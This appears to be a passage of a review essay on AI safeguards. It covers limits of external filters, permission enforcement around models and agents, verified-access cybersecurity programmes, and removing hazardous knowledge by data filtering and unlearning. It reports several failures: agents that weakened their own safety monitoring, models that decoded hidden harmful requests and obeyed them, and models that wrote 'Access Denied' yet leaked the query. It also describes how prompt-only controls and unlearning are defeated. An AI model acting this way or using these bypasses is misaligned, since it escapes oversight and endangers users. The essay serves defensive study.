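A provider could instead use a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that the provider would still have to make sure the filter itself was safe. That is a real difficulty. They also argue that the provider might then use the filter in place of the model. This is less convincing, because a filter only has to judge requests and need not be useful for anything else. The main objection to a filter this powerful is its cost.

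### Does the model have to be the judge?

The theorem shows that some models cannot be protected by a fast outside filter, but Ball and colleagues built the model in the proof for that purpose. They concede that its behaviour is contrived, but argue that a filter imposed by an outsider, such as a regulator without access to the weights, should work for every model, so a single exception is enough. They also point out that security flaws that once seemed artificial have later led to real losses, including a theft of over $60 million in cryptocurrency in 2016. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but not evidence that ordinary models behave like the constructed one.

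The experiments in the final version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) do not close this gap. They tested two small filters from 2024 on 1,097 known adversarial prompts. One filter let through 34% of the prompts and the other 79%. Disguising the prompts raised these figures to as much as 88% and 92%. The disguises probably exploited the filters' limited abilities, but the filter that missed 79% of the undisguised prompts has more ordinary problems than a lack of computing time.

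The main theorem also does not cover filters that read the model's internals. An activation probe can read the activations of a model that has already solved the puzzle, so it does not have to solve the puzzle itself. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) similarly argues for monitoring internal states because outside guards have no access to what happens inside the model. The final version of Ball and colleagues' paper moves the claim about intelligence and judgment to an appendix, and concludes that filtering requires access to the model's internals and resources comparable to the model's own. A provider could meet the first condition by giving separate software access to the internals and letting it make the decision. So even if judgment has to draw on the model's computation, the model does not have to be the judge. A probe might still fail, however. Glukhov and colleagues, who also left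 such methods out of their proofs, warned that it could be hard to guarantee that these methods detect forbidden content reliably.

Finally, the theorem gives no reason to think that a model judges itself well. The model in the proof is intelligent enough to uncover the harmful instruction, and it then obeys. Ball and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fairoze and others in which Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral models did much the same. Given prompts inspired by the proof, they recovered the hidden requests and produced harmful answers despite their safety training. One possible reason is that a model may uncover such a request only after it has started writing, when refusal training has less effect. Newer models may do better, but these models failed to refuse even though they had the advantage over an outside filter that the argument relies on.

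## Identity checks and permissions enforced around the model

A hospital's AI assistant should show a patient's record to the patient's doctor and withhold it from an office clerk, even if both ask in the same words. Refusal training alone cannot produce this behaviour, because anyone can type that they are a doctor. Separate software has to establish who is asking, for example by checking a password or a hardware key. The provider can then either tell the model who is asking and rely on it to apply the permissions, or have other software apply them.

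### Telling the model who is asking

Klisura and colleagues tested how well models apply permissions stated in the prompt. They started from Spider and BIRD, two collections of questions that a model has to translate into SQL, the usual language for querying databases. They gave each of 233 databases four roles. One role can read everything, one can read only some tables, one can read every table but only some columns, and one can read very little. For a user *u*, a query *y* is allowed if

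tables(*y*) ⊆ *T*(*u*), and columns(*y*, *t*) ⊆ *C*(*u*, *t*) for every table *t* that it uses

where *T*(*u*) is the set of tables the user may read and *C*(*u*, *t*) is the set of columns the user may read in table *t*. The system should answer a question if some allowed query answers it, and refuse otherwise. An ordinary program applied this rule to label about 55,000 questions.

The team compared three designs:

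- Direct decision: one model receives the question and the policy, and writes either a query or a refusal.
- Separate verification: one model writes a query without seeing the policy, and a second model compares the query with the policy.
- Fine-tuning: the model trains on Spider questions paired with the correct query or refusal, then decides directly.

The table gives F1 scores for refusals, which combine the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden questions the system refused. A perfect system scores 1. The prompts for the first two designs contained no worked examples.

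| Model | Spider, direct | Spider, verified | Spider, fine-tuned | BIRD, direct | BIRD, verified | BIRD, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | – | 0.70 | 0.85 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 0.83 | 0.88 | – | 0.76 | 0.85 | – |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Verification helped every model in the table, and it helped the weakest most. The verified scores are nearly equal, apparently because GPT-4o-mini did the checking in each case. When Llama or Mistral checked GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider, the score was about 0.67, lower than GPT-4o-mini's score without verification. Verification also made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse on both collections when the prompts included worked examples. Fine-tuning gave the best score on Spider, the source of its training data, but generalized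 poorly to BIRD.

Longer policies made all three designs less reliable. On BIRD, the verified score fell from 0.90 for policies averaging 2,700 characters to 0.69 for those averaging 22,700. The reported leakage rate (the share of requests wrongly permitted) rose from 5.5% to 33%. The 33% is hard to reconcile with the 97.4% recall that the paper reports for the same policies. If recall were the share of forbidden questions refused, leakage could be at most 2.6%. At least one of these numbers must measure something other than what the paper describes, so the comparisons between designs are probably more trustworthy than any single rate.

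Most mistakes occurred when a user had permission to see only part of the data. In one example, a user could see employees' names and departments but not their salaries, and asked for the average salary in each department. The direct design produced a query that read the salary column, and the verifier caught the error. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then supplied the query anyway.

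Newer models would probably do better than these. But the test was also easy in some respects, because each prompt stated the user's identity and policy correctly and each query named the tables and columns it would read. A database can check such a query with the same rule that produced the labels, without misreading a long policy.

A model's awareness of permissions can still be useful. In a simulation of 2,000 requests, an agent that kept retrying denied queries made 5,168 calls to the model, while one that checked permissions first made 2,734. The average time per request fell from 4.4 seconds to 0.5. Klisura and colleagues therefore recommend combining this awareness with independent checks.

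### Credentials for knowledge in the weights

A database can't check permissions for knowledge that exists only in a model's weights. *SudoLM* (2024) trained a model to give privileged answers only when the user's query contained a secret key. In tests on two applications, this method controlled access effectively and kept the model useful for general questions.

The key resembles a password, but the model checks it. Ordinary software rejects a password with a single wrong character, while a trained model might accept a nearly correct key, depending on how it generalises. The key also doesn't identify anyone, since a user can pass it to a friend. A provider could keep the key secret and have its server insert it after a successful login. This would fix the authentication, but the model would still enforce the restriction, and anyone with the weights could try to remove that restriction through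 further training.

Permissioned LLMs, a 2025 method that Klisura and colleagues describe, divides the training records into domains, such as finance and healthcare. All users of a domain need the same credentials, and developers fine-tune the model separately for each domain. If each domain has its own added weights, ordinary software can leave out the weights for domains the user isn't allowed to access. But the domains are broad, so they could separate finance from healthcare but not a hospital's doctors from its clerks.

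### Checking permission before retrieval

Confidential records don't have to be in the weights at all. A hospital can keep them out of the training data, store them in a database and give the model only what each question requires. The decision and enforcement points that Baracaldo recommends for AI applications can then work much as they do in other software. Suppose a clerk asks the hospital's assistant to summarise a patient's record:

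1. Identity: the clerk signs in, and the hospital's software ties the session to the clerk's account. Nothing the clerk types afterwards can change this.
2. Decision: the model turns the question into a search. An enforcement point intercepts the search, ignores any identity claimed in the text and attaches the one from the session. The decision point looks up the policy and finds that only clinicians may read the record.
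3. Retrieval: the enforcement point blocks the search and returns a standard message. For a clinician, it would fetch that record and no others.
4. Answer: the model tells the clerk that the record is unavailable. It could not reveal the contents even if the clerk persuaded it to try, because it never received them.

This arrangement can meet Anderson's requirements fairly well. The clerk cannot alter the monitor through the conversation, the code that checks permissions can be small, and every access passes through that code as long as the model has no other route to the database. But the search must use the clerk's permissions, because the assistant's own permissions may cover every patient's records.

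Explicit policies can also include exceptions. Baracaldo describes "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open the chart of a patient normally treated by someone else. Software can confirm from hospital records that the doctor works in the emergency department, but a model that reads the same claim in a prompt would have to guess whether it was true.

Database permissions no longer protect a record once it enters the model's context. Suppose a doctor asks for a letter to a patient, and the patient's record contains a note that the doctor may read but the patient may not. The database has already released the note, so only the model's judgement or another check can keep it out of the letter. If the assistant saves a summary in a shared memory, a clerk might later retrieve it without opening the record. Baracaldo raises a similar concern about a guard that reuses examples of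 previously approved actions, because an employee's access may have ended since the approval. The record could also contain planted instructions to send it elsewhere.

### Matching the policy with the mechanism

Baracaldo's framework, published in September 2026, helps identify which of these risks software can control reliably. It matches strict policies with hard enforcement and fuzzy ones with soft enforcement, and accounts for where in the system enforcement happens. Systems that divide a complicated instruction into small steps and check the model's work on each fall between hard and soft enforcement.

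Baracaldo warns against writing a strict policy into a prompt and hoping the model obeys, and calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. The approach is popular because it takes only a sentence and appears to work for any policy. In tests Baracaldo cites, an attack defeated this kind of access control in four agents, as well as three dedicated guards that relied on language models. Baracaldo still thinks it is useful to describe the policy in the prompt as guidance, as long as something else enforces it.

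The table applies the framework to several policies. The first three rows follow Baracaldo's examples, and the last extends the framework to restricted knowledge.

| Policy | Type | Suitable enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Only certain staff may open this database | Strict | Access control at the database |
| Remove names and social security numbers | Strict | Pattern matching, perhaps with a looser statistical match as well |
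| Prevent hateful speech | Fuzzy | A trained classifier |
| Give detailed virology answers only to vetted biologists | Strict about the person, fuzzy about the topic | An identity check and a classifier |

Baracaldo also advises against using a model to guard itself, because whatever misleads the model may mislead its guard too. Adding other layers of defence can create conflicts between their policies. One rule might forbid an agent from sending email while another requires it to alert an emergency contact. Formal policy languages let software find such conflicts and apply a rule about which policy prevails. Many systems with natural-language policies instead apply whichever policy most resembles the request, which is a poor way to settle a conflict.

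### Monitors of what an agent does

An agent that has read a confidential record can email, copy or upload it. Each action passes through software that can check it first, and a monitor that receives every action can enforce a list of forbidden ones exactly. It also helps to prevent the agent from changing the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

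CaMeL, a 2025 design, separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a planning model that receives the trusted user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted documents and extracts values from them. An interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers.

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to send test results to the specialist named in a referral letter, and someone has planted instructions in the letter. The planning model never reads the letter, so the instructions cannot add a step to the plan, but they can still change a value the plan uses, such as the specialist's address. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that using two models protects the sequence of actions but not the data that flows through it. To address this, CaMeL labels the results with their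 permitted readers, so the interpreter can refuse to send them to anyone else.

The guarantee depends on the interpreter and labels being correct, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that a formal treatment of information flow exposed holes in CaMeL's defences. The restrictions also make CaMeL somewhat less useful. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that it completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. The paper adds that monitors of this kind cannot check whether a permitted value is correct. For example, a maintenance agent could report that a healthy machine is about to fail, and the report would still pass every check on sources and permissions.

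With several agents, a label can get lost in more places. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to agents arranged in a tree, based on the principle that information must not become more trusted when one agent passes it to another.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes ARM, which leaves the agent unchanged and puts a proxy between it and its tools. The proxy checks each call against fixed limits, a graph of where the data came from, constraints based on the tool's inputs, and the operator's rules. If any source of a call's data is untrusted, ARM treats the whole call as untrusted.

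Chinaei claims that ARM has all three of Anderson's properties. ARM runs in a separate process from the model, which supports the claim that it is tamperproof. Mediation is complete only if the operator sends every tool call through the proxy, as Chinaei acknowledges. The enforcement code is about 910 lines of Python with deterministic rules, so verifying it is plausible, but Chinaei has tested it rather than proved it correct.

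ARM also addresses information leaked by denials. If a monitor stops an agent from opening a patient's file at an HIV clinic, the agent may infer that the file exists and mention it in an email. ARM therefore records the denial and blocks the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. As the algorithm is written in the paper, the blocked call then counts as a new denial, so it seems that an agent could make no more tool calls after its first denial. Chinaei accepts that the rule can block harmless calls and miss delayed leaks. ARM blocked the attacks in all three constructed scenarios and added less than a millisecond per call, but three scenarios are too few to show how it would perform in ordinary use. ARM also does not cover malicious users, who are a central concern for restricted knowledge.

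### Tether and its proved policies

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents that can run any command on a computer. The text of a command may not reveal what it will do, so Tether runs it in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into simple actions, such as reading a file or uploading it. A policy engine written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, then decides whether the effects become permanent.

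Tether gives every file a label, such as Public or Secret, and the agent's context has a label too. In simplified form, the labels change like this:

reading file *r*: *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*r*)

writing file *r*: σ(*r*) becomes σ(*r*) ⊔ *T*

Here *T* is the context's label, σ(*r*) is the file's label and ⊔ picks the stricter of the two. Once an agent has read a Sensitive file, anything it writes from its context is labelled at least Sensitive. Copying a file passes its label directly to the destination. An agent can therefore upload a public report, but if it then copies a sensitive inventory into that report, Tether blocks the same upload command.

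Sistla and colleagues proved seven guarantees about their 24-rule policy, for any number of actions. Two of these are that Secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start, and that data labelled Secret never leaves the local network. The proofs cover only the simplified actions, so the trusted computing base still includes the operating-system kernel, the tracing software and the translation from system calls. Testing revealed gaps in that translation. After the gaps were fixed, an AI attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero, though the test covered only ten tasks.

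On two benchmarks, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and interrupted 4.7% of harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model as the monitor, caught 91.6% and interrupted 9.7%. Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions caught 89.2% and interrupted 3.5%. However, the team refined Tether's policy partly by running it on benchmark data and excluded attacks that Tether could not trace. The team also estimates that 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other need their content interpreted, which no formal monitor can do. For example, an agent could put a harmful change in a file it has permission to edit.

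Restricted knowledge in the weights poses a similar problem. Tether can label a file because it is a distinct object, but nothing labels a fact that a model recalls. If an agent writes a dangerous biological procedure from memory, the context may still be labeled Public. The operator could label the context Secret from the start to account for what the weights contain, but Tether would then treat everything the agent wrote as Secret.

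### Harmful content and unauthorised actions

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal suits harmful content but not unauthorised actions. They treat the harm in content as a function of the output alone, so a model can learn to recognise it and avert it by not producing the text. An action is different because its safety depends on permission:

authority used by the action ⊆ authority that the user granted

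The same command to delete an account may be right for one user and wrong for another. Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot make a model's actions safe, and that an external reference monitor has to enforce least privilege.

Three earlier studies give good evidence against relying on a model to refuse unauthorised actions, though they don't prove that every kind of training must fail. A model trained to resist planted instructions carried out an unauthorised account deletion in 78% of attacks that lacked familiar warning signs, although the original model refused. Models trained this way also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. Frontier models without this training kept to least privilege throughout fewer than 15% of requests.

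Li and Zhao count leaked secrets as harmful content. This works for information that nobody should receive, but not for a payroll record, which is a proper answer for the payroll office and a breach for anyone else. The rule for restricted knowledge therefore has the same form as their rule for actions:

release answer *y* to user *u* only if *K*(*y*) ⊆ *A*(*u*)

where *K*(*y*) is the restricted knowledge that the answer reveals and *A*(*u*) is the restricted knowledge that the user may receive. For a record in a database, software can look up both. For knowledge in the weights, an identity check can establish *A*(*u*), but something must still judge *K*(*y*) from the text. Moving enforcement outside the model solves only the first half of the problem. If the policy bans some knowledge for everyone, identity doesn't matter, and refusal at least has the kind of information it needs.

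An operator can put the user's authority in the prompt, as Klisura and colleagues did, and models then apply it correctly much of the time, so Li and Zhao also go too far in saying that this authority is absent from what the model reads. Other software still has to establish the user's permissions before the model can help apply them.

### Verified access to cybersecurity capabilities

Developers now check users' identities before relaxing some of their safeguards on cybersecurity, where the same skills serve defenders and attackers. OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April, OpenAI stated in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should increase with trust, validation and safeguards.

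The tiers are now called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants need a government ID and must sign in with a physical security key. Organisations switch on access for particular projects, according to an OpenAI help page. Blue reduces refusals on some models, but OpenAI's most capable general model, Astra, requires Red. GPT-6.1 Terra has a fail-safe default, applying the standard safeguards even to an approved customer if a request leaves out the Daybreak setting.

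Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. The two higher tiers allow penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
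| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Testing power grids and other critical systems | Organisations, after a review with the US government | 25 |

Individuals show a photo ID, and organisations also provide their business registration. For the higher tiers, organisations must attest that they have background checks in place and control the devices their staff use. Administrators can follow least privilege by assigning access by role or workspace. On Anthropic's developer platform, the check on user limits fails closed: an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it corrects the problem. Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse, which is a form of Saltzer and Schroeder's compromise recording.

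Both programmes combine a fairly hard check on the person with softer checks on the request. Approved users can still encounter refusals and blocks, and Anthropic prohibits extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier. These checks are necessary because verifying someone's identity does not establish their intent. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but a dishonest employee, a malicious user in the terms of Anderson's panel, could still misuse the access.

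The identity system also becomes part of the trusted computing base, and it can have faults. After finding a technical problem in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their holders to reapply.

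## Removing knowledge by filtering data or by unlearning

Refusals, classifiers and identity checks are necessary because the model holds knowledge that some of its users should not get. A developer can instead try to leave that knowledge out, which applies least privilege to the model itself. A program that drafts insurance letters has no use for advanced virology. If it lacks that knowledge, it can't disclose it and needs no monitor for it. The blog post that accompanied *Deep Ignorance* argues that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it never refuses.

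Developers can filter restricted knowledge out of the data before training, or train a model on everything and then try to make it unlearn the restricted part. The evidence for filtering is considerably better, though most of it comes from small models.

Researchers also need a way to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing it. Most use WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and test proxy knowledge, which is related to hazardous knowledge but fairly harmless itself. The biology questions have four options each, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

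### Filtering with keywords and a classifier

The most thorough public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more instructional and specialist material. The filter looked for documents about biological threats in two stages:

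1. Keywords: a language model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. More than 90% of documents passed at this point.
2. Classifier: a small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the flagged documents and picked out the ones to remove.

Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training because the keyword stage is a simple text search and the classifier runs on fewer than a tenth of the documents.

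The team compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every document the keywords flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it removed only 4.96% of documents because the classifier cleared nearly half of those the keywords had flagged.

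The team had to fix WMDP before using it to measure the effect of filtering. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, and the team had trained its unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they performed about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

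*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. Removing material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to chance. The reduction was useful, but much of the capability remained.

### How long the ignorance lasts

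Leaving knowledge out matters most for open-weight models, because their users can remove any other safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* therefore tested its filtered models by training them on documents about the withheld subject, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. It reports that they resisted relearning the subject more than ten times as well as models protected after training. Further training on harmless text, which tends to weaken refusal, restored none of the missing knowledge.

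Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of ten thousand steps costs less than $100 in rented computing, and they judge it enough to restore the performance lost to filtering. *Deep Ignorance* accepts that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. It expects data to be the main obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. If so, filtering raises the work factor mainly by forcing an attacker to find the missing documents. That would stop many novices, but it is a much weaker barrier against someone who already knows the specialist literature.

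The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the withheld documents to include errors, then mixed the rewritten documents into the final phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

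Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this may be because a model can be toxic without knowing anything precise, while scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering is more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Hazardous biology is therefore a fairly favourable case for filtering.

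### Filtering single tokens

Removing a whole document because of one dangerous passage also discards the useful text around it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes filtering individual tokens instead. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for restricted knowledge, because small models can learn enough of it to test, and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology.

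A classifier labels each token using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" can belong to virology or to computer security. The model is then not trained to predict the flagged tokens, which either stay in the text or are replaced with a blank marker so that the model never sees them. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the model's biology ability less than document filtering did.

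Rathi and Radford measure the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to match it on medical text

For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 when they replaced the tokens, compared with about 30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. It scored close to chance on two medical exams. It answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one of its answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

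Rathi and Radford found that knowing less about a subject can make a model better at learning to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model that had never seen the medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused only slightly more ordinary questions. Their explanation is that the model only had to recognize that the material was unfamiliar. This model was worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer would struggle to give it different rules for different branches. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

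### What happens as models grow

The slowdown increased steadily with model size across the models Rathi and Radford tested, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the data.

Filtering hurt the larger models more, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. One test scored how well a model ranked the effects of mutations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

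In the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, so the average loss is a poor guide to the other families. The team also trained each model only once.

Undoing the filtering also took more compute in larger models. Restoring the lost performance took less than half an exaFLOP (10¹⁸ calculations) at 150 million parameters and 14 to 24 exaFLOPs at 3 billion. But even 24 exaFLOPs takes at most 20 hours on one modern chip, which costs about $80. Most of the withheld sequences are public, so there is little of the data shortage that may protect the *Deep Ignorance* models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

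Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less data for recovery, as a share of the original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need more. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text to train on, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Neither study gives much evidence about models hundreds of times larger than those tested.

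### What RMU does to a trained model

Developers must filter data before training, and few can afford to retrain a large model each time they find restricted knowledge in it. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge after training. The best-known method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published in 2024 together with the WMDP benchmark. RMU is obsolete as a defence, but papers from 2026 still use it as the main comparison.

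RMU trains on two sets of text: forget text, about the restricted subject, and retain text, which represents everything the model should keep. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives its loss in this form:

loss = ‖ **h**(forget) − *c***u** ‖² + β · ‖ **h**(retain) − **h**₀(retain) ‖²

**h** is the model's activation at a chosen layer, and **h**₀ is the original model's activation at the same layer. The vector **u** has length 1 and a random direction, *c* sets how far to push the activation along it, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

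The first term pulls the activations for forget text towards an arbitrary point, and the second keeps the activations for retain text where they were. Suppose activations have two dimensions, **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A passage about a pathogen with the activation (2, 1) contributes 4² + 7² = 65 to the loss. After training moves the activation to (5, 8), the passage contributes 1. If the activation for a history passage drifts from (3, 4) to (3, 5) during training, the second term adds β × 1, which discourages the drift. Later layers then receive a meaningless activation for the pathogen passage and a normal one for the history passage.

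Unlearning works well on multiple-choice tests. *RA²* (2026) reports that RMU cut the score of Zephyr, an older open model, from 63.7% to 27.3% on WMDP's biology questions and from 44.0% to 26.7% on its cybersecurity questions. Putting a harmless question first hardly changed the result.

However, like the loss in refusal training, neither term measures whether the facts are still in the weights. The first term becomes small as soon as the activations at one layer are in the wrong place.

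RMU can also damage related knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on three kinds of text: the restricted subject, related material that the model should keep, and unrelated material. It measured how much each method changed the model's sensitivity to its individual weights. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the change was 7.05% on the restricted subject, 6.04% on related material and 0.24% on unrelated material. The model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) also rose roughly a hundredfold on related material. A developer who checked only the restricted subject and unrelated text would have missed this damage. Three of the other methods barely changed the model's sensitivity to its weights, even for the restricted subject.

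### Suppressed or erased

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to mid-2026, distinguishes three levels of unlearning. With behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the knowledge in response to ordinary prompts. With attenuation, the traces of the knowledge inside the model become weaker. True forgetting would leave the model equivalent to one trained without the material. According to the survey, hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, which none of the methods it reviews achieves.

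In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (October 2026), training cut Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with hazardous requests by 91.4% but only lowered its accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from 49.32% to 48.01%. According to the paper, this is because the method mainly steers the model towards refusing open questions. Anyone who can narrow a problem down to a few options can still get the facts from the model, so the method is much closer to refusal training than to removing knowledge.

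Multi-step questions are a stricter test. Suppose a model has unlearned that a certain Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. It may fail when someone asks for his country of citizenship, yet answer correctly when asked on which continent he held citizenship. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote questions with six logical structures and tried them on six unlearning methods and three models. They scored each method by

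forgetting = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

With one method on Llama-3.1-8B, forgetting was 59.0% for direct questions but 27.6% for questions that required reasoning backwards from a consequence. A few methods increased the model's accuracy on some indirect questions.

Qian and colleagues then tried three ways of recovering forgotten answers without giving the model any new information. After unlearning with RMU, they recovered 59% to 74% of the seemingly forgotten answers to direct questions on Llama-3.1-8B, and 18% to 34% on the larger Qwen3-32B. After unlearning with PALU, they recovered at most 4% on Llama, but PALU also halved the model's score on a reasoning test, whereas RMU preserved over 99% of that score. No unlearning method made the model forget thoroughly while also resisting recovery and keeping the model's abilities intact.

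The facts in these tests came from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, so the exact rates may not apply to hazardous biology. RMU on Llama was also a weak test, because it had removed only 22% of the direct answers. But unlearning can't have erased an answer that the model can reproduce without receiving new information.

### Methods that resist relearning

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a test that distinguishes hidden knowledge from relearned knowledge. They split the restricted facts into sets of 80% and 20%, with as little overlap as possible, and made the model unlearn both. They then retrained it on the larger set and tested it on the smaller one. Since the retraining revealed almost nothing about the smaller set, any improvement on it suggests that those facts were still in the weights.

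RMU did badly. Its accuracy on the held-back cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6% to 28.7% after unlearning, then rose to 54.6% after retraining.

Xiao and colleagues trace this to the geometry of the activations, which vary mostly along a few dominant directions that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning changes the activations mainly along those directions, and retraining on any related text moves them back. With some simplifying assumptions, they derive

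share regained along a direction ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* · σ² · *T*)

where σ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. If *c* × *T* is 1, a direction with a variance of 4 regains 98% of what it lost, while one with a variance of 0.04 regains 4%.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions before calculating the loss, so training has to make its changes along the remaining ones. The projection it uses is much the same as the one Coalson and Hong applied to refusal directions. MCU works best when added to two existing techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer away from their original values, and CIR removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

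The table shows accuracy on the held-back questions. The last column is a test of general knowledge, on which the original model scored 65.1%.

| Subject and method | Before | After unlearning | After retraining | Lost accuracy regained | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% | 52.8% |
| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking and CIR | 57.6% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% | 65.0% |
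| Cybersecurity, the same with MCU | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% | 64.7% |
| Biology, RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% | 45.5% |
| Biology, MLP Breaking and CIR | 64.0% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 18% | 64.8% |
| Biology, the same with MCU | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% | 64.5% |

This large improvement comes with almost no loss of general knowledge. MCU helps much less when added to RMU alone, so most of the gain comes from the combination. Xiao and colleagues focused on retraining and left several other kinds of recovery to future work.

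Filtering is still the stronger option where a developer can use it, though the margin depends on the filtering method. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing the version of token filtering that replaces the tokens took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

### When the knowledge comes from outside

A model that lacks certain knowledge can still use it when it appears in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on prohibited subjects, prevented much of this and worked well alongside filtering. But no defence it tested withstood further training combined with relevant text in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also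 counts online retrieval as a limit on what any change to training can guarantee.

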